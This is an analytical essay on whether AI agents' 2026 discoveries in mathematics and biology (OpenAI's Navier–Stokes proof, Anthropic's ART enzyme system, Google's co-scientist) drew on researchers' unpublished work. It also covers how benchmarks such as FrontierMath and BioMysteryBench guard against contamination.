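The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the agents were to use a force if nothing had leaked. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that the pair's work had leaked at 10%, and that a leak would have made the agents certain to use a force. The observer should raise that estimate to 69% if the agents had a 5% chance of using a force without a leak, but only to 18% if they had a 50% chance.

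The true chance was probably much closer to 50% than to 5%. The agents could read a cached copy of the web, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work. The official problem allows a force in versions C and D, and OpenAI says it assigned separate groups of agents to those versions. Some agents would therefore have started on the forced problem even if nobody at OpenAI had heard of Buckmaster and Alpöge. According to Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026), OpenAI's 166-page paper places its proof in a line of research that includes work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine says that both teams relied heavily on the two mathematicians' ideas.

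However, OpenAI does not say when it handed out versions C and D. If it handed them out on 1 September, as part of a plan to cover every version, we can't infer anything about the pair's work from the choice. If it added them on 4 September, someone may have heard by then that the pair were using a force. Buckmaster says OpenAI's staff told him that they had started on the unforced problem. Dated prompts would show when the versions were handed out, and OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts.

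The cached web could have included earlier papers, talks and online discussion by anyone in the field, but not the papers the pair published two days after the agents had finished the proof.

OpenAI also points out that its Euler result differs from the pair's. Sébastien Bubeck told journalists that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The result is good evidence of the model's ability. A force of zero is smooth, so a singularity without any force is a stronger result than one with a smooth force, and the pair had not claimed it. The agents therefore can't have copied a finished proof from the drafts, but they could have picked up a hint, since Buckmaster thought the pair's work on weaker friction suggested a path to the unforced case.

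The Euler result is weaker evidence about where the Navier–Stokes proof came from. Scientific American reports that this proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. Two teams that start from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers would probably produce similar proofs, so the similarity is only weak evidence of a leak. OpenAI's statement that the proofs "differ significantly" is also weak evidence against a leak, because the pair had no proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations to compare with OpenAI's, and a model can learn a useful step from a draft without reproducing the rest.

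### What the rumour told OpenAI

OpenAI says that the rumour, together with the new model's performance, inspired it to try the Millennium problems. The rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a forced version of the Euler problem, not a Millennium problem. But it made a solution seem achievable enough to justify spending millions of dollars on the attempt.

Suppose a full-scale attempt costs $5 million and a company gives it a 2% chance of success. The expected cost of a solution is then $250 million. If a rumour that somebody has just succeeded raises the estimate to 20%, the expected cost falls to $25 million. The company now has a good reason to try, even though the mathematics is no easier.

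A short rumour can't contain much of a proof. Six Millennium problems were open at the time, so if each had two possible outcomes, four yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify a problem and its outcome. But a few more words could have helped considerably. If OpenAI had heard "They used a smooth force", it would have known which version of the problem to concentrate on and whose papers to read. That would also explain the similarity that alarmed Buckmaster, without any use of his Codex sessions.

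It therefore matters what OpenAI heard and when. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it tried the problem because of internet rumours that Anthropic's models had solved one of the Millennium problems. In *A Modest Proposal*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit traced the first public rumour of this kind to 4 September, three days after OpenAI says it began. Private versions were already circulating. Buckmaster heard one on 2 September from a colleague, who had heard it from an analyst in Britain, and Alpöge had received tips that somebody had passed information about their progress to OpenAI.

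Buckmaster also confirmed part of the rumour in an email on 3 September, while the agents were running. He told the OpenAI mathematician that he and Alpöge had work they were confident in and would publish shortly, but he didn't name an equation or a method. The mathematician replied that any details would be useful "to avoid competing". OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention this exchange, so readers can't tell from it whether the people directing the agents knew of the emails.

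In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) compares the case with computer security. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy had recently argued that a rumour of a bug is now enough for somebody to find a way to exploit it, because anyone can set agents to look for it. The comparison fits because in both fields a computer can check whether the search has succeeded. A team that knows there is something to find can run thousands of agents and use the checker to discard failed attempts.

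Acting on a rumour does not make the proof any less the agents' own work, since they still had to find the argument. But the result is not evidence that AI could have recognised for itself that the problem was ready to be solved, because OpenAI followed people working in the field who had already chosen it. *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on AI overtaking scientists, reports that Sara Hooker, co-founder of the AI company Adaption, thinks agents are still poor at asking the questions that drive discovery.

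### "Cannot rule out" and "impossible"

On the calls of 6 September, Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI's staff told him that it did not look up user data, and did not answer when he asked again about training.

Direct access seems the least likely of the four routes. On 8 September OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work "through any means" before it was public. Bubeck told journalists, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. The agents also did not go straight to the forced Euler problem, which the pair had already solved, and this counts slightly against their having had access to the drafts.

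Bubeck's answer is only about prompts, though. OpenAI made two public statements about training, the first in its announcement and the second a day later to the New York Times. Smithsonian Magazine presents them together.

| | 8 September | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose use of OpenAI's tools | Buckmaster's and Alpöge's | Buckmaster's |
| Which tools | All OpenAI products | Codex |
| Which period | No limit | "the last two months" |
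| What material | De-identified data derived from their use | Prompts |
| What it might have affected | OpenAI's models | "the system", including through training |
| OpenAI's conclusion | An effect is unlikely, but OpenAI "cannot rule out" one | An effect is "impossible" |

The second statement sounds like a correction of the first, but both can be true because the second covers much less.

The statement covers the most important period. It goes back two months from 9 September, to 9 July, so it includes the 15 August breakthrough and everything Buckmaster typed into Codex about it. If the statement is accurate, the model did not learn the finished Euler proof from his prompts.

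It leaves out Alpöge, which is a serious gap. Buckmaster says that Alpöge sent him the first AI-generated version of the Euler proof, so the decisive session may not have been Buckmaster's. It may also have been with Claude, in which case OpenAI would not have had it. The word "prompts" is also narrow, because a coding agent reads the files that a user gives it access to and writes replies. OpenAI may have meant to include these, but its wording does not make this clear.

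The statement also leaves out about the first ten months of the project. Buckmaster describes those months as slow, but the pair were already strengthening earlier results. Before August they had obtained a singularity with a smooth force for the equations for fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand. Some of that work may date from before 9 July. Drafts from those first months could have contained useful ideas for making the force smooth, even though the Euler proof did not exist yet.

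OpenAI has not explained why it chose two months. If the pair had opted out of training, or had used accounts that OpenAI excludes from it, the company could have denied any influence for the whole year. OpenAI may take at least two months to turn conversations into training data, which would rule out influence from the recent sessions but not from the older ones. It may also have been answering only for the period that people were asking about.

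By October OpenAI appeared to have extended its denial. Research POP, summarizing Howarth's article, reports that the company's investigation had confirmed that "their recent Codex activity" could not have influenced the model or the result. "Their" would include Alpöge, and "activity" is broader than "prompts", but the wording comes from a summary of a news report and may not be OpenAI's own. "Recent" also still limits the period covered, and OpenAI carried out the investigation itself.

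### What "improve our models" permits

Users often agree to let a company use their conversations to improve its models without knowing what that involves. Willison is frustrated by this unclear wording, which could cover several quite different practices.

The most direct way to use conversations in training is to fine-tune a model on their text. A developer could also keep only the user's question, for example by turning a lemma from a draft into a training task that Lean grades. Or the developer could use conversations only to find the kinds of task the model handles badly, then write new training examples for them. Writing new examples would probably pass on little of a particular research project, while fine-tuning on the text could pass on a great deal.

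Removing personal details from the data would not prevent this. De-identification protects people by deleting information such as names and addresses, but deleting Buckmaster's name would leave a lemma about smooth forces unchanged.

According to Popular AI, OpenAI may train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on content from its business products or its API, the interface through which programs call the model. In his statement, Buckmaster wrote that he paid OpenAI a large bill from his research funds, but he did not mention the type of account or its settings. Training on the two mathematicians' sessions would have broken OpenAI's rules if both had used only business accounts or the API and had not chosen to share their data. The rules would have permitted training on sessions from a personal account if its user had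 not opted out.

An opt-out protects only the account that uses it, so every collaborator who pastes in the shared draft needs one too. David Krueger, an AI researcher and founder of the non-profit Evitable, says in 张 that even people who never use these systems can't be sure their information is safe. The article gives the example of an outside reviewer who might upload a confidential grant application to an AI model for help in assessing it. Some funders, including the Wellcome Trust, have banned this.

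Some researchers have restricted how they or their students use AI. Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at the University of Münster, now uses it only to check code for errors, after replacing the names of variables and parameters with generic labels. Samuel Mehr, a cognitive scientist at the University of Auckland, forbids students to upload protected information to commercial models and advises them not to use the models at any stage of research. Generic labels can hide what an experiment is about, but they would do little to hide a mathematician's unpublished idea, because the idea is the argument itself.

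### Analysing conversations in aggregate

A company could learn something valuable from researchers' conversations without training a model on them. In Science, Howarth considers what would happen if a company analysed many conversations together. As Research POP explains, this could reveal which problems are attracting attention, where researchers are stuck and which projects seem close to a breakthrough. The company would not have to identify anyone or reproduce a result.

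This is a particular risk in small fields. If a company sorts conversations by topic, and the only two people discussing singularities with a smooth force triple their use in August, a list of fast-growing topics would show that something had happened, even with every name removed. The number of people asking about algebra homework would reveal little about any one of them. The company could reduce the risk by reporting only topics with, say, at least 100 users, but it would have to apply that rule to its own staff as well as to outsiders.

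A promise not to train on someone's data may not rule this out. Research POP advises researchers to check separately what an agreement says about de-identified analysis, aggregated information, retention and human review. It also warns that deleting a conversation may not immediately erase every copy. Researchers with very sensitive work can run a model on their own computers, although this takes technical skill and the model may lack some features.

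Howarth presents aggregate analysis as a possible risk, not as an explanation of the Navier–Stokes proof. There is no sign that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress in this way, and the rumour is enough to explain why it started when it did. But aggregate analysis would have a similar effect to the rumour, since a company could use either to decide where to direct its agents. OpenAI's statement of 9 September is about influence on "the system", so it would not clearly cover an analysis that influenced only the staff's choice of problem.

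### A model that changed during the attempt

OpenAI says that it was still training the model during the attempt, and that it switched the agents to a further trained version when one became available. It does not say in the announcement when it made the switch or what the additional training contained.

The switch makes it harder to say what produced the proof. The earlier version may have found the main idea and the later one completed it, or both steps may have required the later version. If the additional training included successful attempts by the agents, the later version could have learned from the model's own Euler proof.

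The few days between the two versions were probably too short for OpenAI to add new user conversations, so the model's earlier training matters more. OpenAI says that it had been training the new model since 28 August, and by 1 September the model was already performing far better than its predecessors. It almost certainly wasn't trained from scratch in those four days. OpenAI probably started from an existing model, and the new one would have kept what that model had learned from its training data. An investigation of only the data added after 28 August would miss most of what the new model had learned.

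### Who deserves the credit

People can settle much of the question of credit without knowing what was in the training data. Fefferman calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster says the basic idea came neither from the pair nor from a language model, and he thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced Euler problem, and it does not intend to claim the Clay prize.

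*Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, criticises OpenAI for listing itself as the only author of its Navier–Stokes paper. Readers of the paper can't distinguish the origin of the strategy from what OpenAI's staff and agents contributed. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone and notes that the paper acknowledges both mathematicians and AI models, despite its single corporate author.

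Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, a newsletter on AI in science, suggests that this dispute and Thom's complaint form a pattern, but two unconfirmed complaints are weak evidence of one. Many mathematicians now use OpenAI's products, so somebody will often have discussed a problem with ChatGPT before OpenAI solves it. If three groups are working on a problem and each independently has a 70% chance of using the company's tools, the chance that at least one does is 97%. Such overlap will be common even if OpenAI never trains on the conversations. It also means that OpenAI could collect a lot of unpublished work if it did train on them.

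Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, expects scientists to lose many of these races even without leaks. In 张, he argues that already published knowledge is enough for increasingly capable agents to keep making discoveries. The Navier–Stokes case fits this prediction well, because the most important earlier work was public. But the prediction can't show that a particular model made its discovery without using private data.

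On 16 September the journal Nature published an editorial on such disputes. According to 张's summary, it called on AI companies to work with scientists on a reliable and transparent way to recognise contributions. It also called for independent verification, more openness about how a result was obtained, and proper acknowledgement of earlier research. OpenAI had offered the pair some of this when it proposed to show them its prompts. But prompts can't show what a model learned in training, which Buckmaster had asked about twice.

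### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's records of its training data, often called data lineage. They would show which datasets went into each stage of training, where the data came from and which dates it covered, both for the model that found the proof and for every earlier model it was built from. An independent auditor could check whether any of the data came from Buckmaster's or Alpöge's accounts. If OpenAI had removed the account details, the auditor would have to search the data for the mathematics in the pair's drafts, including reworded versions. That would require the drafts from the pair and permission from OpenAI.

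The auditor would also need to see any synthetic data and automatically graded tasks that OpenAI had made from user conversations, because a search for the original text could miss them. Access logs would show whether anyone had opened the sessions. Dated prompts and the staff's messages from 1 to 5 September would show what the staff knew about the pair's method when they directed the agents.

OpenAI could also repeat the attempt from a checkpoint whose training history contained none of the pair's sessions, giving the agents a copy of the web frozen before 1 September. The staff would have to use the original problem statements and leave out everything they have learned since. If the agents found a similar proof, that would show the sessions were not necessary, but they might still have contributed to the original attempt. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the earlier checkpoint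 might be less capable or the agents might be unlucky, so OpenAI would need to run the experiment several times.

That would be expensive. OpenAI says the agents generated about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. Each attempt would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison used to estimate the cost of the whole effort. Repeating the Euler result would be much cheaper, since it took fewer than 100 agents, but its proof is the least like the pair's.

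Outsiders can already compare the published proofs. Any proof of this length contains arbitrary choices, such as the values of constants, the order of the lemmas and the names of objects in the Lean code. If OpenAI's proof and Buckmaster and Alpöge's shared many such choices that did not come from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, a leak would be more likely. But the similarities could also arise because Buckmaster and Alpöge used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their work, and the company's newer model may tend to make the same choices.

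## Two biology findings that matched unpublished work

Within three weeks of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, was asking much the same question about Anthropic's model that Buckmaster had asked about OpenAI's. Anthropic had announced on 23 September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in a DNA database. Rodríguez Mestre had been studying the same enzymes for years without publishing, and had used Claude for the work. A similar case occurred in 2025, when Google's AI co-scientist took two days to propose an explanation that José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had reached but not yet published.

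### A repeat beside a known enzyme

Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that make DNA copies of RNA. Many bacteria use them to defend against phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and some phages carry them too. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a family of these enzymes in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. Each enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and an array, a stretch of DNA in which a short sequence repeats about every 200 letters. The researchers call the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

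Anthropic compares the system to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. CRISPR also has an array of repeats, which the cell copies into short RNAs that guide an enzyme to the DNA it cuts. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) explains that an ART array has 3 to 21 copies of its repeat and none of the cas genes that accompany CRISPR. The array does produce distinct short RNAs. In published data from one *Staphylococcus* phage, they made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Anthropic's scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does.

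Biologists already knew about the enzyme. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that the announcement angered some of them, and quotes a widely shared post arguing that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute, called the result "genuinely intriguing". Both reactions seem fair, because a pattern can be easy to see and still be worth following up, as the CRISPR repeats were when biologists first noticed them.

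A finding that can be stated briefly could leak more easily than a long one. The core of the ART finding fits in one sentence, "these enzymes have a repeat array next to them", so a single line in a draft could have revealed it, whereas no short remark could contain the whole Navier–Stokes proof.

### What the agents did and what people did

Anthropic's staff gave the agents, which ran on Claude Mythos 5, a single brief to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins). One agent planned and carried out each task while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. Constantin reports a total of 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens in 21.5 hours, with no human input. The agents collected about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports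 for people to read.

One of those reports described ART, which came out of a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, checked whether any known system had the same pattern, and looked for earlier papers on it. Yoon and colleagues think language models have an advantage here over standard software, which sorts sequences by features chosen in advance and so misses other oddities.

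Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) calls the discovery autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) found a more detailed account in the technical report, in which the agents ran the search alone and afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the discovery was "mostly, though not entirely" Claude's. The agent saw the repeats during the search, so the claim of autonomy is stronger for that observation than for the work that turned it into a paper.

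Even in the first phase, people had contributed more than the short prompt suggests, because they chose the enzyme. Yoon and colleagues note that in bacteria a reverse transcriptase often sits beside a partner protein and RNAs that don't code for proteins, so a specialist would expect to find something by searching near these genes. Specialists may also have influenced the model before anyone wrote the brief. Anthropic describes the group as a single team whose work ranges from training Claude in biology to running experiments. If that training included examples of how biologists search genomes, some of the agents' judgement came from the people who chose the examples.

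Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin makes a related objection in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He thinks such systems do "grunt work" very well when specialists direct them, and points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

### Mestre's account and Anthropic's reply

Mestre came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". According to Bot Mutiny, which draws on New York Times reporting, the team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with them. Recul, drawing on CNN, reports that Mestre's private Claude account held dissertation drafts and his analyses of the enzymes. Mestre says the team knew about the repeats more than a year before the announcement, and that Anthropic's result is "essentially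 the same finding".

Mestre told the New York Times in September that he was worried Anthropic had used the team's information to train later models. In October, he told CNN that he was not claiming Anthropic had deliberately taken his work and could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on far more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. That could be true even if no data ever left his account.

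Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, gave it some support when he told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." If specialists were already discussing the repeats at conferences, Anthropic's biologists could have heard about them there. But Shipman may have meant only the enzymes, which were already in the literature. Amodei also acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways.

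Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". This doesn't contradict Mestre, whose team had published nothing. 张 reports that the company also narrowed its claim, saying Claude's particular contribution was recognising that the known enzymes belong to a larger system. Mestre says his team had already recognised this. If he is right, ART was not new to the world in Boden's sense, although Anthropic was the first to publish it. Outsiders can't check his account until they see his dated drafts.

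Anthropic's denial about training is much broader than OpenAI's. The company said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The denial has no two-month limit, and Anthropic did not concede that it "cannot rule out" an effect. However, Anthropic lists user data among the sources used to pretrain Claude Opus 5.5. The two statements may be about different models, since Mythos 5 ran the search, or "user data" may mean something other than transcripts. Anthropic could clear this up by naming the model and saying whether the denial also covers material derived from conversations, such as summaries or training tasks.

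The internal evidence from Mythos 5 doesn't settle the matter either. Yoon and colleagues traced the agent's observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which is good evidence that it detected the pattern in the sequence it was reading. But a model that had learned from a draft that these enzymes come with repeats would presumably show the same signals when it read the repeats. A leak might instead have affected why the agent stopped at that enzyme. The side path counts slightly against a leak, because a model that already associated the enzymes with an interesting array might have gone to them sooner.

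Mestre can investigate more easily than someone looking for a forgotten paper, because he has the suspected source. He could turn off web access and test whether Mythos 5 completes distinctive sentences from his drafts. He could also test whether it connects the nickname "jumbotrons" with these enzymes. If no public text used the nickname for them before September 2026, a model trained earlier should not make that connection. A correct completion would be strong evidence of exposure to the drafts, but a failure would be only weak evidence against it, because the Qwen experiments showed that later training can easily hide such traces.

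### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents built on the company's Gemini 2.0 model. Gottweis and colleagues describe the design in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025). A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. One agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, and another criticises them. A third ranks them in a tournament, comparing two at a time in simulated debates and giving the winner rating points, as in chess. Other agents combine and rewrite the best hypotheses, and the cycle repeats.

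Penadés tested it on a question his group had already answered. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and usually a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which species the phage can infect. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs, which spread by exploiting phages. The question was why nearly identical cf-PICIs appear in different bacterial species when a typical phage infects only a narrow range of hosts.

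The group's experiments showed that a cf-PICI builds its own head, which can leave the cell without a tail. The head then attaches to tails from phages that infect other species, and these tails deliver the cf-PICI's DNA to new hosts.

The researchers gave the co-scientist a prompt of about a page, with background on cf-PICIs, references to earlier papers and the question of how the elements reach so many species. It included none of the unpublished experiments. Two days later the system returned five ranked hypotheses, the top one being that cf-PICIs interact with tails from a wide range of phages. Penadés told the BBC that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and that the company said it did not. He also said the other four hypotheses made sense, and that his group had started working on one it had never considered.

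New Scientist then pointed to a paper that Penadés's group had published in 2023 and had supplied to the system. Its title is *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. With that paper in hand, the remaining argument is short:

1. A cf-PICI makes its own head and takes its tail from a phage (the 2023 paper).
2. The tail determines which species a phage can enter (textbook biology).
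3. The same cf-PICI appears in species that no single phage infects (the prompt).
4. It therefore probably uses tails from several kinds of phage.

The group had not drawn this conclusion in 2023 because it thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. New Scientist suggested that the system might have succeeded by overlooking this apparent restriction. Penadés agreed that all the pieces had already been published separately, and said the system had put them together.

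This is idea-level overlap with the source named in the prompt. The system added a real step, since a capable group had not published it in two years, but the step was small. The people who wrote the prompt also knew the answer, which may have influenced the background they chose to include, even if they gave no deliberate hint. Someone who didn't know the answer might have included facts about the bacteria instead of the phages.

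Press reports compared the co-scientist's two days of work with the group's decade. The group spent much of that decade finding the elements and doing experiments, which the co-scientist did not do. A fairer comparison would be with a biologist outside the group who had read the same page and papers, but nobody made that comparison.

### What repeating each attempt could show

The co-scientist's success can be explained without a leak of private data, because so much of the answer had already been published. But the same published work that helps defend the company against the charge of using private data also reduces the credit its model deserves.

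The co-scientist's answer is a hypothesis, so a reader can compare it with the material the system had. A repeat of the test could also remove sources one at a time. If the system still ranked the tail hypothesis first without the 2023 paper in the prompt and with the paper blocked from its searches, it would need less help than the objection implies. Gemini might still have learned the paper in training, and ruling that out would require a checkpoint from before 2023, which would be much weaker. Having someone who doesn't know the answer write the prompt would be easier, and would remove the doubt about whether the prompt hinted at the answer.

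For ART, the raw DNA is public, so researchers can repeat the search. The simplest check is to run a repeat-detection program, without a language model, on the DNA around the 200,000 enzyme clusters. Such programs have existed for decades, and other biologists have already searched genomes for new systems by looking for repeats. If the program ranks the ART arrays near the top of its list, anyone who looked could have made the observation. If it ranks them low, among thousands of uninteresting repeats, the agent's choice needs more explanation.

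Researchers could also give the original brief to models that can't have learned from Mestre's account, such as another company's models, provided his team hadn't used those too. As with the smooth force in the Navier–Stokes case, the match is weak evidence of a leak if these models often report ART, and stronger evidence if they almost never do. The test would need several runs, because the agents found ART on a side path and could easily take a different one. Each run would use about 215.6 million tokens, while OpenAI's Navier–Stokes attempt used about 600 times as many.

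All these models would need to work without the announcement, the preprint and the press coverage, which have been on the web since September 2026. As developers train new models, there will be fewer whose training data doesn't include this material.

### How often coincidence produces a match

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that this is the normal pattern, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, several people are likely to take the next step. Merton thought many apparent single discoveries would have been made more than once if other researchers had not stopped working on them after reading the first announcement.

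Merton and Elinor Barber collected 264 cases of multiple discovery. A list of multiples can't give a base rate, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Derek de Solla Price got round this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with a simple model. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each pick an apple at random from a tree with 1,000 apples. The chance that exactly k people reach for the same apple is roughly

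P(k) = e^(−1) / k!

which gives numbers close to Merton's.

| People who reach the same apple, or make the same discovery | Price's model | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

In the model, about 368 apples have exactly one taker, so 63% of the people who reach for an apple choose one that someone else also chose. That percentage is the chance that a discoverer, human or AI, has company. The model's fit doesn't prove that science works this way, and real problems are not equally attractive. Merton's data include more discoveries with six or more claimants than the model predicts, which suggests that some problems attract many researchers. An array resembling CRISPR is probably one of those, since every biologist who searches genomes knows what the discovery of CRISPR led to.

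Most such matches would not look like Mestre's, because the other discoverer would already have published or would make the discovery years later. Suppose that one shared discovery in ten is in somebody's unpublished drafts when a model's version appears, and that half of the groups with such drafts have used the same company's tools. The chance of a match like Mestre's is then about 0.63 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 3%. If AI companies announced 100 findings, about three would match the unpublished work of one of their own users, even without a leak. The last two inputs are guesses, but the result would have to be far lower for a single match to be strong evidence of a leak by itself.

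Two discoveries listed as multiples may also be less alike than they seem. In a 1959 essay on energy conservation, Thomas Kuhn counted twelve people who grasped essential parts of the idea within a few years, and found that hardly any two had said the same thing. The ART dispute needs a similar comparison, because Mestre's team may have described the repeats without the partner gene, or may have had the whole system and more.

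Merton could usually establish independence from letters, notebooks and the distance between two laboratories. None of these is available for a model whose training text came from almost everyone. Geoffrey Irving predicts that agents will keep making discoveries from published knowledge alone, which is another reason to expect coincidences. He stresses that an AI can reach a result before a scientist does even if nobody uploaded a draft, because agents are getting better at solving problems. When asked about the prediction, OpenAI declined to comment and Anthropic did not respond.

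Both biology cases fit Irving's argument. The co-scientist needed one published paper and a fact from a textbook, and the Claude agents needed a public database. But that doesn't rule out a leak, just as it didn't for the Navier–Stokes proof.

The argument makes a testable prediction. If agents anticipate scientists' unpublished work by reasoning from public knowledge, they should do so about as often for groups that never use Anthropic's tools as for similar groups that do. Suppose half of the groups in a field use Claude, and Anthropic's agents anticipate the unpublished work of 40 groups. About 20 of those groups should be Claude users. A number as high as 35 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

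Researchers would have to find the 40 by asking groups in the field rather than counting complaints, because scientists who have shared drafts with Claude have more reason to complain. They would also need to compare groups doing similar work, because teams that mine databases probably use AI more than teams that grow bacteria. Database teams also make the kind of discoveries that an agent can make.

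### Tests that keep the answer out of print

A test that uses unpublished measurements can avoid much of this argument. Anthropic used one such test, supplied by the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, in assessing Claude Mythos Preview. The online note *Dyno Therapeutics* describes the task. The model receives a small set of biological sequences with measurements of how well each one works. It has to predict how well other sequences work and then design new ones that work as well as possible.

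The prediction score is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking of the sequences and the measured ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The design score is the true performance of the best sequence the model proposes. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology have taken the same test. On average, Mythos Preview did better than three-quarters of them on both parts and better than 90% on prediction, but it did not beat the best person on either part.

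Because the sequences are unpublished, the model can't have learned the answers from the literature. The results of the people who took the test also provide a baseline, which the ART search lacks. A model may still benefit from published methods and work on similar molecules, as the human candidates presumably did. The data could also leak each time a candidate or model takes the test, which has been in use for eight years.

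The protein-folding competition CASP works on the same principle. Entrants predict the shapes of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet released. Each round uses new structures, so a leak from one round has little effect on the next.

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions that specialists wrote about real datasets, such as which gene the experimenters had switched off or which virus had infected a patient. Each answer is a fact about the data's origin, often confirmed by a separate laboratory test, rather than a researcher's interpretation of the data. A model therefore can't score well just by repeating published interpretations, and a question can have a definite answer even if no expert can find it. Up to five specialists tried each question. They solved 76, and Mythos Preview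 averaged 30% on the 23 that none of them solved.

That design allows published datasets. A dataset used to test whether the model can identify a switched-off gene may have come from a paper that names the gene, and the model can download material from public databases during the test. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest questions by combining data analysis with knowledge from the literature. That is useful in a research assistant, but it means a high score doesn't show whether the model worked out the answers or recognised the data.

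Each model tried every question five times, which gives a partial check on whether it remembered the answers. Among the questions Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it was right in at least four attempts on 86% of those a human had also solved, but on only 44% of those no human had solved. A model that remembered an answer would tend to give it every time, so the inconsistent successes on the questions no human had solved look more like searching and sometimes getting lucky. The consistent successes could come from memory or from a reliable method.

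Genentech and Roche addressed this more directly in CompBioBench, a set of 100 tasks that Anthropic describes alongside its own. They altered real datasets or generated artificial ones, and scrambled or removed identifying labels. Opus 4.6 still scored 81% overall and 69% on the hardest questions. Removing labels stops a model from looking up a dataset by name, but a model that can spot a repeat array by reading a sequence may also recognise a familiar sequence without its label.

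## FrontierMath and First Proof: problems kept secret from the models

Mathematicians can run a test like CASP using theorems they have proved but not yet published. Epoch AI keeps the problems in its original FrontierMath benchmark private so that it can reuse them on every new model. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, uses each set of problems once and then publishes everything.

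### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath has several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Each answer is a whole number or a formula, so a program can grade a model's response by comparing the two. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatic grading also makes the problems suitable for reinforcement learning. A developer that held both the problems and the answers could train a model on them.

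In early 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had promised not to train on them. Epoch created a held-out set of problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see, so that people would not have to rely on that promise.

The promise did not rule out other uses of the problems. For example, a developer could test ten checkpoints on them and release the one with the best score. If the checkpoints were equally good and each solved about half of 250 problems, luck alone could put the highest score about five percentage points above the average.

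A held-out set can reveal training on the shared problems, because a model that has memorised their solutions should do worse on problems it hasn't seen. But with 250 shared problems, 50 held-out ones and a success rate of about half, a gap of up to 15 points could easily be chance. A small gap doesn't rule out such training either. Spiesberger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on reworded questions from a test can also raise scores on the test's other questions, so training on the shared problems could raise a model's score on the held-out ones too.

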